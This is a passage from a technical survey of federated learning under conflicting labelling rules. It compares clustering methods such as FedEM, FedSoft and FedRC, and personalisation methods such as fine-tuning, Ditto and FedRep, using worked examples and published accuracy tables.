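Hard clustering also leaves small groups with little training data. Even if the server identifies every member of a three-client group, the group's model trains on only those three clients' data and learns nothing from other groups after the models separate. This loss can be large when the groups agree on most labels. For example, a group that swaps 1 and 7 and a group that swaps 3 and 8 label the other six digits the same way, but hard clustering makes each learn those six from its own images. CFL limits the loss by starting each cluster from the shared model, which has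 already learned from everyone's data, but later training no longer pools the examples on which the groups agree.

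## Soft clustering, and clusters that form around the wrong difference

Hard clustering assumes that each client follows exactly one labelling rule. This may be wrong for a phone that parents and children share, because its data reflect two sets of tastes. Ruan and Joe-Wong (2021) use this example in *FedSoft* to argue for soft clustering, which lets one client's data help train several models.

### The mixture assumption

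*Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions* (Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues, 2021) begins with the case where all clients see the same kinds of input but their labelling rules may differ in any way. Another client's labels then tell a client nothing about its own rule, so it can use that client's data only as unlabelled inputs. In the worst case, even unlimited unlabelled inputs reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs by at most a constant factor, a result proved for cases in which some available model fits the labels perfectly. Collaboration can therefore bring a large gain only if the clients' rules have something in common.

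Marfoq and colleagues assume that $K$ underlying distributions produce all the data. Client $i$ draws each example from distribution $k$ with probability $\pi_{ik}$, and its $K$ weights add up to one. If the distributions have the same inputs and differ only in their labelling rules $P_k(y\mid x)$, client $i$'s own rule is

$$P_i(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{ik}\,P_k(y\mid x).$$

They prove that the client's best predictor is then the same weighted average of the best models for the $K$ distributions. Clients with very different weights can still help one another, because they all supply examples of the same $K$ rules. Each client needs its own data only to estimate its weights.

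The assumption fits a clinic where one radiologist reads 70% of the scans under guideline A and another reads the remaining 30% under guideline B. A model that isn't told who read a disputed scan has to compromise between the guidelines, as a global model shared by groups A and B does, so some error is unavoidable even within this one clinic.

The assumption fits less well if a clinic consistently follows A for small nodules and B for large ones. With equal weights, a blend of the two rules gives each label a probability of one half on every disputed scan, although the clinic's labels are perfectly predictable from nodule size. The clinic needs either a third model or weights that depend on the scan. Isaksson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2022) provide such weights in *Adaptive Expert Models for Personalization in Federated Learning*. Each client trains a small gating network that takes an input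 and returns a weight for each shared model and for a model the client trained alone. The network can overfit because it learns from one client's data. They tested it on unevenly distributed labels, rotated images and handwriting, but not on conflicting labels.

### FedEM step by step

FedEM, by Marfoq and colleagues, is a federated version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with a hidden source. EM alternates between guessing the source of each example and refitting the models to those guesses. Let $p_k(y\mid x)$ be the probability that model $k$ gives to label $y$ for input $x$. One round runs as follows.

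1. The server sends all $K$ models to the clients.
2. For each of its examples $(x_{ij},y_{ij})$, client $i$ computes the responsibility of each model, which is the estimated probability that the example came from distribution $k$:
$$\gamma_{ijk}=\frac{\pi_{ik}\,p_k(y_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\pi_{il}\,p_l(y_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}.$$
3. The client sets its weight $\pi_{ik}$ to the average of $\gamma_{ijk}$ over its $n_i$ examples.
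4. The client trains every model on all its data, multiplying each example's loss by $\gamma_{ijk}$.
5. The client returns the $K$ models, and the server averages each one across clients, as in FedAvg.

To predict, client $i$ computes $\sum_k\pi_{ik}\,p_k(y\mid x)$ for each label. The weights never leave the client.

Suppose a client gives equal weight to two models, which assign the correct label of one example probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The responsibilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the example has three times as much influence on the first model's training. If the client's weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the responsibilities would be 0.96 and 0.04. A client's other examples therefore affect how an ambiguous example is divided between the models.

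FedEM can also find the weights of clients that follow a single rule. Suppose two trained models follow guidelines A and B exactly, the guidelines agree on 60% of scans, and a clinic that follows A starts with equal weights on the two models. On disputed scans, only A's model gives the clinic's labels any probability, so A's model has responsibility 1. On the other scans, both models fit the labels equally well, so the responsibilities equal the current weights. The weight on B's model falls from 0.5 to $0.6\times0.5=0.30$, then to 0.18, and below 0.01 after eight rounds.

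From then on, the clinic's undisputed scans train almost only A's model. If each client follows a single rule, FedEM therefore turns into hard clustering, and a small group again learns nothing from the others. FedEM also requires more communication and computation. With $K=3$, a FedEM client transfers six models per round and trains three, whereas an IFCA client transfers four and trains one.

Marfoq and colleagues compared FedEM with other methods by local accuracy, using three models for every dataset:

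| Dataset | How clients differ | Purely local | FedAvg | CFL | FedEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | A true mixture of labelling rules | 65.7% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uneven label frequencies | 70.2% | 78.2% | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Uneven label frequencies | 31.5% | 40.9% | 41.5% | 44.1% |
| FEMNIST | One writer per client | 71.0% | 78.6% | 73.5% | 79.9% |
| Shakespeare | One character per client | 32.0% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 46.7% |

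FedEM did best where its assumption held and where label frequencies differed between clients, and it gained little on the two datasets that divide naturally by person. The gain on CIFAR-10 was spread across clients, with 90% of them reaching at least 78.1% accuracy under FedEM, compared with 72.4% under FedAvg. Two models gave most of the gain on CIFAR-10, and using more than three added little.

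The clients in the image datasets did not disagree about labels, so these results are weak evidence that FedEM can separate conflicting labelling rules. The convergence theorem guarantees only that FedEM approaches a stationary point of the mixture's likelihood, where the models need not correspond to those rules.

### FedSoft: one local model instead of K

Ruan and Joe-Wong reduce the work per client. In FedSoft, each client finds the shared model with the lowest loss on each of its examples. Its weight $u_{ik}$ on shared model $c_k$ is the fraction of examples that this model wins. The client then trains a single model $w_i$ by minimising

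$$F_i(w_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_{ik}\lVert w_i-c_k\rVert^2.$$

This is the FedProx penalty with several reference points, and it pulls the client's model towards the weighted average of the shared models. To update $c_k$, the server samples clients in proportion to $u_{ik}n_i$ and averages their models. Each client therefore trains only one model, however many clusters there are.

The drawback is that a client with mixed data uses one set of parameters to improve several shared models. Ruan and Joe-Wong's convergence proof therefore assumes that the distributions within a client have similar best models, which is false when those distributions follow opposite labelling rules.

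The problem appears in their own regression test, where two groups of 50 clients held data from two linear rules in proportions of 10:90 and 90:10. A model with the right coefficients would have a squared error of 1, but the best shared model for each rule had errors of 29.5 and 21.8. These errors imply that each shared model lay 36% to 41% of the way from the rule it fitted better to the other one. With proportions of 30:70, both models lay near the midpoint, which brought back much of the error floor.

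On handwritten letters, FedSoft's client models scored 90.9%, compared with 65.2% for IFCA and 63.6% for FedEM. This comparison heavily favours FedSoft, because Ruan and Joe-Wong measured the scores on the clients' training data and gave each FedEM client only its highest-weighted model instead of the blend. FedSoft's shared models had a smaller lead on separate test data. On lower-case letters, each method's best shared model scored 70.3% for FedSoft, 67.4% for FedEM and 58.5% for IFCA.

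### How label frequencies and image styles attract clusters

IFCA and FedEM both measure how well a model fits a client by its loss on the client's examples. A low loss may mean that the model follows the client's labelling rule, but it may also mean that the model was trained on many examples of the client's common labels or many images in the client's style.

Early in training, label frequency alone can determine which model a client moves towards. Suppose two models cannot yet recognise anything and predict each label as often as it appears in their training data. "Cat" makes up 80% of the labels in the first model's data and 20% in the second's. For a picture labelled "cat", FedEM gives the models responsibilities of 0.8 and 0.2, whatever the picture shows. A client with many pictures labelled "cat" therefore moves towards the first model, even if it uses "cat" for different animals than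 that model's other clients do. Its data then make "cat" even more frequent in the first model's training, which attracts more such clients.

Style can have the same effect. A model trained mostly on blurred photographs can have the lowest loss on a client's blurred photographs, even if its training labels followed conflicting rules.

Part of the cause is FedEM's assumption that the $K$ distributions have the same distribution of inputs. If some clients photograph mostly cats and others mostly ships, FedEM's formula treats the resulting difference in loss as a difference in labelling rules. Marfoq and colleagues note that dropping the assumption would require generative models, which also learn how the inputs are distributed.

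Guo and colleagues checked which differences between clients existing methods detect. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with uneven label frequencies, and each client drew one of twenty image styles and one of three label mappings at random. They ran IFCA, FeSEM, FedEM and FedSoft until convergence and counted how the classes, styles and mappings were spread over the clusters.

None of the four methods separated the three mappings. IFCA, FeSEM and FedEM tended to put data with the same label into the same cluster, and IFCA and FeSEM also grouped data by style. FedSoft's clusters followed no clear pattern.

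### FedRC: dividing by label frequency

Guo and colleagues propose that clusters should separate clients with different labelling rules and keep all other clients together, because clients that differ only in label frequency or style can share a decision boundary. Their method, FedRC, changes the objective that FedEM maximises. With $n$ examples in total, it maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\ln\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{ik}\,\frac{p_k(y_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}{p_k(y_{ij})}\right),$$

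where $p_k(y)$ is the frequency of label $y$ in the data on which model $k$ trains. FedEM's objective is the same without the division. The ratio measures how much more probable the label becomes once the model has seen the input, so a model gets no credit for predicting a label that it would have predicted anyway.

The updates follow FedEM's, with the ratio in place of the probability:

$$\gamma_{ijk}=\frac{\pi_{ik}\,p_k(y_{ij}\mid x_{ij})/p_k(y_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\pi_{il}\,p_l(y_{ij}\mid x_{ij})/p_l(y_{ij})},\qquad \pi_{ik}=\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j}\gamma_{ijk}.$$

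Clients again train every model on their data, weighting each example by $\gamma_{ijk}$. The server estimates $p_k(y)$ as the total responsibility of model $k$ for examples with label $y$, divided by its total responsibility for all examples.

In the cat example, the untrained models now score $0.8/0.8$ and $0.2/0.2$. Both equal 1, so the picture counts equally towards each model and the feedback never starts.

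Suppose the models later learn to recognise cats and both follow the client's rule, each giving "cat" a probability of 0.95. The ratios are $0.95/0.8\approx1.2$ and $0.95/0.2\approx4.8$, so 80% of the responsibility goes to the model that has seen fewer cats. FedRC thus evens out the labels within each cluster, which goes further than ignoring label frequency. Now suppose "cat" makes up a tenth of both models' data, and the second model follows a rule that calls these animals "dog", giving "cat" a probability of 0.02. The ratios are then 9.5 and 0.2, and the model that follows the client's rule receives 98% of the responsibility.

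Dividing a model's probability for a label by the label's frequency in its cluster can mislead if the label is very rare there. If a model with the wrong rule gives "cat" a probability of 0.02 and only 1% of its cluster's labels are "cat", its ratio is 2. That is higher than the ratio of 1.9 for a model with the right rule that gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 in a cluster where half the labels are "cat". The error limits itself, because misplaced "cat" examples raise the label's frequency in the wrong cluster and so lower that model's ratio.

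The ratio the algorithm computes, $p_k(y\mid x)/p_k(y)$, has no term that corrects for style. Guo and colleagues argue that the exact ratio also equals $P(x\mid y)/P(x)$, in which an unfamiliar style makes both numerator and denominator small and so should cancel. But the algorithm's ratio comes from each model's predictions, so style cancels only to the extent that the model recognises objects in styles it has rarely seen.

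The method also needs each client's label counts, which can reveal what the client's data contain. Guo and colleagues suggest that clients add random noise to the counts. With 100 clients and counts averaging about 45, noise with a standard deviation of 25 did not lower accuracy, but a standard deviation of 100 lowered accuracy on held-out clients from 44% to 28%.

### Results with all three shifts at once

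The main experiment uses 300 CIFAR-10 clients with uneven labels, corrupted images and the three labelling rules described earlier. Every clustering method in the table had three models, the same as the number of rules.

| Method | Local accuracy | Held-out-client accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 30.28% | 30.47% |
| IFCA | 43.76% | 26.62% |
| FedEM | 51.31% | 43.35% |
| FedRC | 62.74% | 63.83% |
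| FedSoft | 83.08% | 22.00% |
| FedRC with one epoch of fine-tuning | 82.81% | 65.33% |

The label mappings limit how well a single model can do on the held-out clients. The two altered rules, $9-y$ and $y+1$, give the same label for classes 4 and 9, but all three rules differ on the other eight classes. The best possible single model is therefore right for two of the three clients on two classes and for one of them on the rest, which gives 40% accuracy. FedAvg (30.5%) and IFCA (26.6%) are both below this ceiling.

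IFCA beat FedAvg by 13 points locally but scored four points lower on held-out clients. It grouped clients by their frequent labels, so each model suited its own clients' common classes and did badly on a balanced test that included the other classes. FedEM's held-out accuracy is slightly above 40%, so its models must have separated the labelling rules to some extent.

FedRC does about equally well on both tests. Its 63.8% on held-out clients is close to the 61.9% that FedAvg reached in a version of the experiment where all clients followed the same rule. FedRC therefore recovered almost all the accuracy lost to the conflicting labels.

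FedSoft's high local accuracy comes from the model each client trains on its own data. Its shared models added almost nothing to the 82.7% accuracy of purely local training. Its low score on held-out clients is consistent with its clusters having mixed all three rules.

Fine-tuning FedRC's models on each client for one epoch raised local accuracy by 20 points. Held-out accuracy changed by 1.5 points, which is within the reported variation. The fine-tuned models match the local accuracy of models trained only on each client's own data. So for these clients, who have about 500 images each, clustering helps only on data unlike their own.

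Guo and colleagues copied CIFAR-10 three times to give 300 clients enough data, so the same picture can appear on several clients under different rules. FedRC also led without the copies, in a test with 100 clients and a different network. Its accuracy on held-out clients was 47.8%, compared with 34.2% for FedEM and 26.1% for FedAvg. But FedRC is more sensitive to client drift. When clients trained for five epochs per round instead of one, its held-out accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.4%, while FedEM's rose from 43.4% to 50.2%.

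### One shift at a time

Guo and colleagues also tested each kind of shift separately, with 100 CIFAR-10 clients. Each cell gives local accuracy and then held-out-client accuracy.

| What differs between clients | FedAvg | IFCA | FedEM | FedRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling rule only | 33.8% / 33.0% | 77.7% / 77.9% | 77.6% / 78.6% | 77.2% / 78.0% |
| Image style only | 70.9% / 79.3% | 71.7% / 80.9% | 69.3% / 80.0% | 68.9% / 81.4% |
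| Label frequency only | 65.9% / 65.8% | 36.7% / 14.8% | 78.0% / 70.0% | 70.7% / 70.6% |

If clients differ only in their labelling rules, IFCA and FedEM do as well as FedRC. They fail in the main experiment because other differences between clients also affect the loss, so the clusters don't follow the labelling rules. IFCA is especially vulnerable to uneven labels, which alone reduced its held-out accuracy to 14.8%. For FedEM, clustering on label frequency is useful for local accuracy, which was 12 points higher than FedAvg's.

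A test with conflicting labels and no other shift therefore cannot expose the problem. *FedDAG* (2026) creates three labelling rules in the same way to test its own clustering method, but it tests them separately from uneven label frequencies. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* includes a harder test that combines conflicting labels with covariate shift.

In another control, Guo and colleagues gave all 300 clients the same labelling rule but kept the uneven labels and corrupted images. On held-out clients, FedAvg reached 61.9%, FedEM 58.0% and FeSEM 48.0%. FedEM and FeSEM did worse because they divided data among three models when a single model could have used all of it. FedEM still had higher local accuracy than FedAvg (64.4% against 53.6%). FedRC reached 64.2% on held-out clients, slightly above FedAvg, so its extra models did not reduce accuracy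 on these clients.

With five labelling rules and five models, FedEM scored 51.8% locally but 17.8% on held-out clients, while FedRC scored 39.3% on both. Local accuracy alone would have favoured FedEM, although its models had hardly separated the rules.

### Choosing one model at prediction time

In these experiments every client follows exactly one rule, so a blend of models should be unnecessary once training is over. Guo and colleagues tested this with 100 clients by comparing three versions of FedRC on held-out clients:

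| Training | Prediction | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Blend of all models | 44.4% | 27.8% |
| Soft | Highest-weighted model only | 48.0% | 29.2% |
| Hard | Highest-weighted model only | 20.5% | 11.5% |

Using one model at prediction time was slightly better than combining several, probably because models that follow another rule predict the wrong label. Restricting each client to one model during training cut accuracy by more than half. The weights are unreliable early in training, and hard choices reinforce themselves, as they do in IFCA. Soft weights let the client keep contributing to the other models until the evidence is clearer. For clients with one rule each, the best version here was soft clustering during training and hard clustering afterwards.

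The number of models, $K$, matters less for FedRC than for the other methods. With 100 clients, increasing $K$ from three to five raised FedEM's local accuracy from 49.2% to 61.1%, but its accuracy on held-out clients rose only from 26.0% to 27.3%. FedRC gained about two to three points on both measures. With two models for three rules, FedRC reached 42.5% on held-out clients, compared with 30.6% for FedEM.

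When the number of rules is unknown, the server can start with too many models and delete those that end up with very little data. This works with FedRC because it does not split clients who share a rule, so surplus models lose their data. Starting with six models and deleting any that held less than 5% of the total responsibility, FedRC ended with the correct three, while FedEM did not find the right number.

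FedRC's models can also share most of their parameters. Three separate models must each learn the same edges, textures and shapes, which do not depend on the labelling rule. Guo and colleagues therefore tried sharing one feature extractor, the part of the network that turns a picture into general features, across all the clusters. This cut the parameters that clients transmit and train per round from 6.7 to 2.3 million and raised held-out accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.4% to 54.5%. The gain was larger than any from changing the number of clusters, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from splitting the data between the models.

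### Clustering on averages for each label

FLAMECHE, a method by Ben Ali and colleagues, removes label frequency from the clustering signal in another way, by comparing clients' average image features for each label. A client with many images labelled "cat" has a more precise average for that label, but not a systematically different one.

The tests of FLAMECHE used 100 clients in four groups and three settings: conflicting labels, different image styles, and rotated images combined with uneven labels. Averaged over the three settings, FLAMECHE reached 64.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.1% for models trained on the true groups, 54.4% for FedAvg and 51.2% for IFCA. Several older methods that did well on one kind of shift lost much of their accuracy in the combined setting.

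FLAMECHE still reacts to style, because blurred or rotated images change the averages. Ben Ali and colleagues count separating groups that differ only in style as a success, but it would be a mistake under Guo and colleagues' principle. The better choice depends on whether the shared network is large enough to learn all the styles.

### Data whose labelling rules change naturally

Relabelled photographs are an artificial form of disagreement, so Guo and colleagues also used two datasets in which the link between inputs and labels changes naturally. The first is used to predict flight delays, and the rule may change with the airlines' schedules. The second is used to predict whether the price of electricity in New South Wales will rise or fall, which depends on changing patterns of consumption. They built two test sets with conflicting rules from each dataset and divided the remaining records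 among 300 clients with very uneven label frequencies.

| Method | Flight delays | Electricity prices |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 51.7% | 48.8% |
| IFCA | 50.1% | 49.7% |
| FeSEM | 51.3% | 50.2% |
| FedEM | 50.4% | 54.8% |
| FedRC | 59.1% | 60.9% |

Both tasks' test sets have two equally common labels, so guessing would score 50%. FedRC was the only method clearly above 50% on both, but its lead of 9 to 11 points was much smaller than on CIFAR-10.

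The experiment is also an uncertain test of disagreement between clients. The labelling rules changed over time, but Guo and colleagues divided the records among clients by label, so one client could hold records from several periods and follow several rules at once. This is closer to the mixture assumption than to groups of clients with opposite rules. The scores are each method's best accuracy on the test sets, so all of them are probably somewhat too high.

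## Personalisation: a model for each client

Clustering relies on groups of clients that share a labelling rule. If every client's rule differs a little from everyone else's, there are no such groups, and each client needs its own parameters. Few clients have enough data to train a whole model alone, so personalisation methods let each client start from, or stay close to, a model that all clients trained together.

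### Fine-tuning a global model

In the simplest method, the clients train a global model with FedAvg, and each client then continues gradient descent on its own data and keeps the result. The local training needs no further communication and works with a global model from any algorithm.

Fine-tuning can quickly undo a compromise between labelling rules. In the earlier example of disputed scans, the global model gives group A's label a probability of $w=0.7$. A clinic in group B fine-tunes this model with the loss $w^2$, so each gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies $w$ by 0.8. After two steps $w$ is about 0.45, so the clinic's model predicts B's label.

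The number of fine-tuning steps determines how much of the global model remains. In the example of 100 clients estimating a mean, suppose the loss is half the squared error and the step size is again 0.1. A client that starts from the global mean and takes $s$ steps ends with weight $0.9^s$ on the global mean and the rest on its local mean. At $\delta^2=0.05$ the best mixture weights the two means equally, and reaching it takes about seven steps. At $\delta^2=0.2$ the best weight on the global mean is 0.2, which takes about 15 steps. A client that trains until its loss stops falling ends with its local mean, the same result as training alone. Fine-tuning therefore helps only if the client stops early or the model has so many parameters that the local data cannot determine them all.

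### Interpolating local and global models

A client can also set the mixture directly. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, analyse two versions. In data interpolation, the client trains one model on a weighted sum of two losses, with weight $\alpha$ on its own data and $1-\alpha$ on a sample of other clients' data. In model interpolation, it blends the predictions of a local model $h_i$ and a global model $h_g$:

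$$\alpha\,h_i(x)+(1-\alpha)\,h_g(x).$$

For a clinic in group B, both versions give A's label a probability of $0.7(1-\alpha)$ on a disputed scan if the local model has learned B's rule. The clinic's own label becomes the more probable one once $\alpha$ exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Data interpolation requires the client to download other clients' examples, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

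Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning*, let each client learn its own $\alpha$. The method, APFL, mixes parameters instead of predictions. Each client keeps a copy $w$ of the global model and a private model $v$, and it uses the mixture $\bar v=\alpha v+(1-\alpha)w$. In every local step it updates $w$ as in FedAvg and updates $v$ to lower the loss of the mixture. It also adjusts the weight with

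$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha-\eta\,\langle v-w,\;\nabla F_i(\bar v)\rangle,$$

which raises $\alpha$ if moving from the global model towards the private one would lower the client's loss. Only $w$ goes to the server.

Deng and colleagues also show that an upper bound on the client's error is smallest when $\alpha = e_g/(e_g+e_l)$, where $e_g$ bounds the global model's error on the client's data and $e_l$ bounds the local model's. This $\alpha$ therefore rises as the client's data diverge from the average and as the client collects more examples. The best weight for mixing two means behaves the same way.

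However, $v$ can cancel the global model. Suppose a client's own optimum is 0, the global model is at 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The client can minimise its training loss by setting $v=-0.7$, which makes the mixture 0. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) notes that interpolation without further constraints can reduce to purely local training. The convergence bound of Deng and colleagues has an error that remains for any $\alpha$ below 1 when clients differ, but the exact solution has no such error if $v$ can take any value. Early stopping or a restriction on $v$ protects the client from overfitting. Mansour and colleagues allow the local model to come from a smaller class than the global one, and their theory suggests that the average client needs many more examples than the local class has degrees of freedom.

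Mansour and colleagues tested these methods on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters, with 2,500 writers as clients. FedAvg's global model reached 84.3% accuracy. Fine-tuning raised this to 90.0%, data interpolation to 90.1% and model interpolation to 90.0%. The differences among these three are within the noise. Two clusters without personalisation reached 89.1%. Writers mostly agree on which character they wrote, so the gain probably comes more from adapting to each writer's handwriting and most common characters than from resolving conflicting labels.

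### Penalising distance from a shared model

Ditto, the method of Li and colleagues, restricts the private model explicitly. Client $i$ minimises

$$F_i(v_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_i-w^\star\rVert^2,$$

where $w^\star$ is the best global model. As in the earlier mixing objective, $\lambda=0$ means training alone and a very large $\lambda$ means using the global model.

In each round, a participating client does two things. It trains a copy of the global model and returns the change to the server, as in FedAvg. It also takes a few steps on its private model,

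$$v_i\leftarrow v_i-\eta\big(\nabla F_i(v_i)+\lambda(v_i-w_t)\big),$$

which adds computation but no communication. The client could instead wait for the final global model and then train $v_i$ once. Both orders give the same solution for strongly convex losses, but Li and colleagues found that training both together worked better for neural networks, especially if attackers had corrupted the global model.

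For a clinic in group B, the penalised loss on a disputed scan is lowest at

$$v=\frac{0.7\lambda}{2+\lambda}.$$

The model gives B's label only if $\lambda$ is below 5. A clinic in group A gets its own label at every $\lambda$, because the global model already predicts it. If all clients share one $\lambda$ that is too large, only the minority gets the wrong label. The penalty also treats all parameters alike, although a conflict over labels may involve only a few of them. Li and colleagues tried two penalties that account for how each parameter affects predictions, but neither improved on the plain distance.

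The Ditto paper also tests the method against three kinds of attack. In one, some clients train on flipped or random labels, which for the honest clients is equivalent to sharing a model with a group whose labelling rule conflicts with theirs. Averaged over datasets and attacks, Ditto's accuracy on honest clients was about six points higher than that of the strongest competing defence. In the other two attacks, clients send harmful parameters directly to the server, so only part of this gain concerns conflicting labels.

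pFedMe, from *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes* (2020), uses the same penalty but optimises the global and private models jointly, with the objective given earlier alongside the threshold theorem. At the solution, the global model is the weighted average of the private ones. In Ditto, the global model does not depend on the private models, so a server can train it with any existing federated algorithm.

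### When fine-tuning beats both the global and the local model

*Federated Asymptotics* (Cheng, Chadha and Duchi, 2022) calculates the exact error of several of these methods for linear regression with very many clients and parameters. Each client has $n$ examples and must estimate $d$ coefficients, with $\gamma=d/n$ greater than 1, so infinitely many coefficient vectors fit its data perfectly. Each client labels its data with its own true coefficients, which lie at distance $r$ from a common centre and $\rho$ from zero. The labels also contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Clients' inputs may also differ.

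With so many clients, FedAvg finds the common centre almost exactly, so its error is $r^2$, the error floor. A client that then fine-tunes until it fits its data perfectly ends at the perfect fit closest to the centre. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, its error is

$$r^2\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}.$$

The client's $n$ examples cover only a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the $d$ directions in which it might differ from the centre, so fine-tuning leaves the rest of the disagreement in place. The second term comes from fitting noise. Fine-tuning is worse than the global model if $\sigma^2$ exceeds $r^2(\gamma-1)/\gamma$. The error of purely local training follows the same formula with $\rho^2$ in place of $r^2$, because it starts from zero instead of the centre.

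Adding Ditto's penalty to the fine-tuning step, known as ridge regularisation, prevents the client from fitting the noise completely. The best penalty is $\lambda=\sigma^2\gamma/r^2$, so clients should stay closer to the global model if their labels are noisy or their data are scarce, and move further from it if they disagree strongly. For $\gamma=2$, $r^2=1$ and $\rho^2=4$, the formulas give these errors:

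| Method | $\sigma^2=0.25$ | $\sigma^2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Purely local, perfect fit | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Purely local, best penalty | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Fine-tuned to a perfect fit | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Fine-tuned with the best penalty | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Cheng and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with the best penalty always beats the global model and is at least as good as local training. Its advantage over local training depends on how much closer the client's coefficients are to the centre than to zero. If half the clients have coefficients $\theta$ and the other half $-\theta$, the centre is zero, $r$ equals $\rho$, and fine-tuning is no better than local training. Clustering would help these clients because it would give each half its own centre.

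Cheng and colleagues then tested the predictions on federated versions of EMNIST, CIFAR-100, Shakespeare and Stack Overflow, a set of posts from a programming forum. Fine-tuned models beat both the global model and purely local ones on all four, and they improved steadily with more fine-tuning steps. The experiments trained only the last layer of an already trained network, so the clients could not damage its features. The steady improvement may not carry over to clients that tune a whole network.

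### Meta-learning a starting point

FedAvg looks for a model that is good before fine-tuning. Per-FedAvg looks for one that is good afterwards, using meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. It minimises the clients' average loss after each has taken one gradient step of size $\beta$:

$$\min_w\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_i\big(w-\beta\nabla F_i(w)\big).$$

This changes the starting point if some clients adapt faster than others. Take the two clients from the discussion of drift, with losses $\frac12w^2$ and $\frac92(w-1)^2$. The best single model is at 0.9, close to client 2's optimum. Client 2 also adapts faster because its loss is steeper. With $\beta=0.1$, one step removes 90% of client 2's distance from its optimum and only 10% of client 1's. The meta-learned starting point is therefore 0.1, close to client 1's optimum. The average loss after one step is 0.02 from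 there, compared with 0.16 from 0.9.

On disputed scans, by contrast, all clients' losses have the same curvature, so all clients adapt at the same speed and meta-learning gives 0.7, as FedAvg does. Any advantage also disappears in this example if clients train to convergence, because the starting point no longer matters. Cheng and colleagues find the same in their linear model, where meta-learning followed by full local training has the same error as plain fine-tuning, and pFedMe has the same error as fine-tuning with a penalty. Meta-learning also requires second derivatives of the loss, or an approximation to them, so it takes more computation.

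Consistent with this, meta-learning performed about as well as fine-tuning in their experiments. But pFedMe did worse than both on three of the four datasets, although the paper that introduced it reports that it beat Per-FedAvg. Cheng and colleagues found pFedMe sensitive to its settings, which may explain the disagreement.

### Shared features with private output layers

The methods so far give each client a full set of parameters. A client can instead share most of a network and keep only its last layer, the head, private. The shared part turns an input $x$ into a list of $k$ features $\phi(x)$, and the client's head $h_i$ turns these features into a label. The clients jointly minimise

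$$\min_{\phi}\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\;\min_{h_i}F_i(h_i,\phi).$$

Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021) propose an algorithm for this, FedRep, in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*. One round runs as follows.

1. The server sends the shared layers to some of the clients.
2. Each client freezes the shared layers and takes many gradient steps on its head, starting from the head it kept from its last round.
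3. It then freezes the head and takes a few steps on the shared layers.
4. It returns only the shared layers, and the server averages them.

An earlier method, FedPer, trains the head and the shared layers together, with the same number of steps for both.

A private head is enough to correct any permutation of labels. A typical classifier's head has a row of weights $u_c$ for each label $c$ and scores that label by $u_c\cdot\phi(x)$. Suppose this head is right for one group, while another group uses the label $\pi(c)$ for everything the first group calls $c$. The second group can use the same rows in a different order, with $u_c$ in row $\pi(c)$. If it swaps the labels 1 and 7, for example, its head swaps those two rows. Each image then has the same loss under the second group's labels as under the first group's, which removes the error floor.

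The repair works only if the shared features still distinguish the classes after averaging. If the clients also share the head, the features may not. Suppose half the clients swap 1 and 7. The best single model then gives both labels a probability of one half on every 1 and every 7, so giving the two digits identical features does not increase its loss. Private heads prevent this. When a client trains on an image, its gradient step moves the image's features towards the head's row for that client's label. For a picture of a 1, clients with the usual labels use row 1 and clients with swapped labels use row 7, but the two rows contain the same weights, so both groups push the features in the same direction. This depends on each head fitting its client's labels before the shared layers change, which is why FedRep trains the head first.

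Collins and colleagues calculate the gain for linear regression. Client $i$'s labels follow $y=w_i^\top B^\top x$, where the matrix $B$ extracts $k$ features from $d$ inputs and $w_i$ is the client's head. If the loss is half the squared error and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the best single model has an average error of

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^m\lVert B(w_i-\bar w)\rVert^2,$$

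where $\bar w$ is the average head. This is the error floor, and private heads reduce it to zero. Collins and colleagues also show that FedRep needs on the order of $d/m+\log m$ examples per client to learn the features, compared with $d$ for a client that works alone. With 1,000 inputs and 100 clients, and ignoring other factors, that is about 15 examples instead of 1,000. Each client must also have enough examples to fit the $k$ numbers in its head.

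Guo and colleagues improved FedRC's accuracy by sharing one feature extractor between its clusters, which is direct evidence that features can be shared even when clients' labels conflict.

### Groups that need different features

All this assumes that one set of features suits every client. Suppose group A's clinics grade nodules by size and group B's by how ragged their edges are, and the two measurements are unrelated. Each grade equals the relevant measurement, which has unit variance. If the shared layers have room for only one feature, it can be size, raggedness or a combination of the two. With half the squared error as the loss and the best possible head for each group, the average error of the two groups is 0.25 whichever feature the layers use. A single model for both groups, which predicts the average of the two measurements, has the same average error, so the private heads don't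 reduce it.

With two shared features, the error falls to zero, because each head can use one feature and ignore the other. More generally, if $G$ equally large groups each rely on a different measurement and the shared layers have $k$ features, private heads leave a fraction $1-k/G$ of the error of a model that always predicts the mean, while a single model leaves $1-1/G$. With ten groups and five features, private heads leave 50% of that error and a single model leaves 90%.

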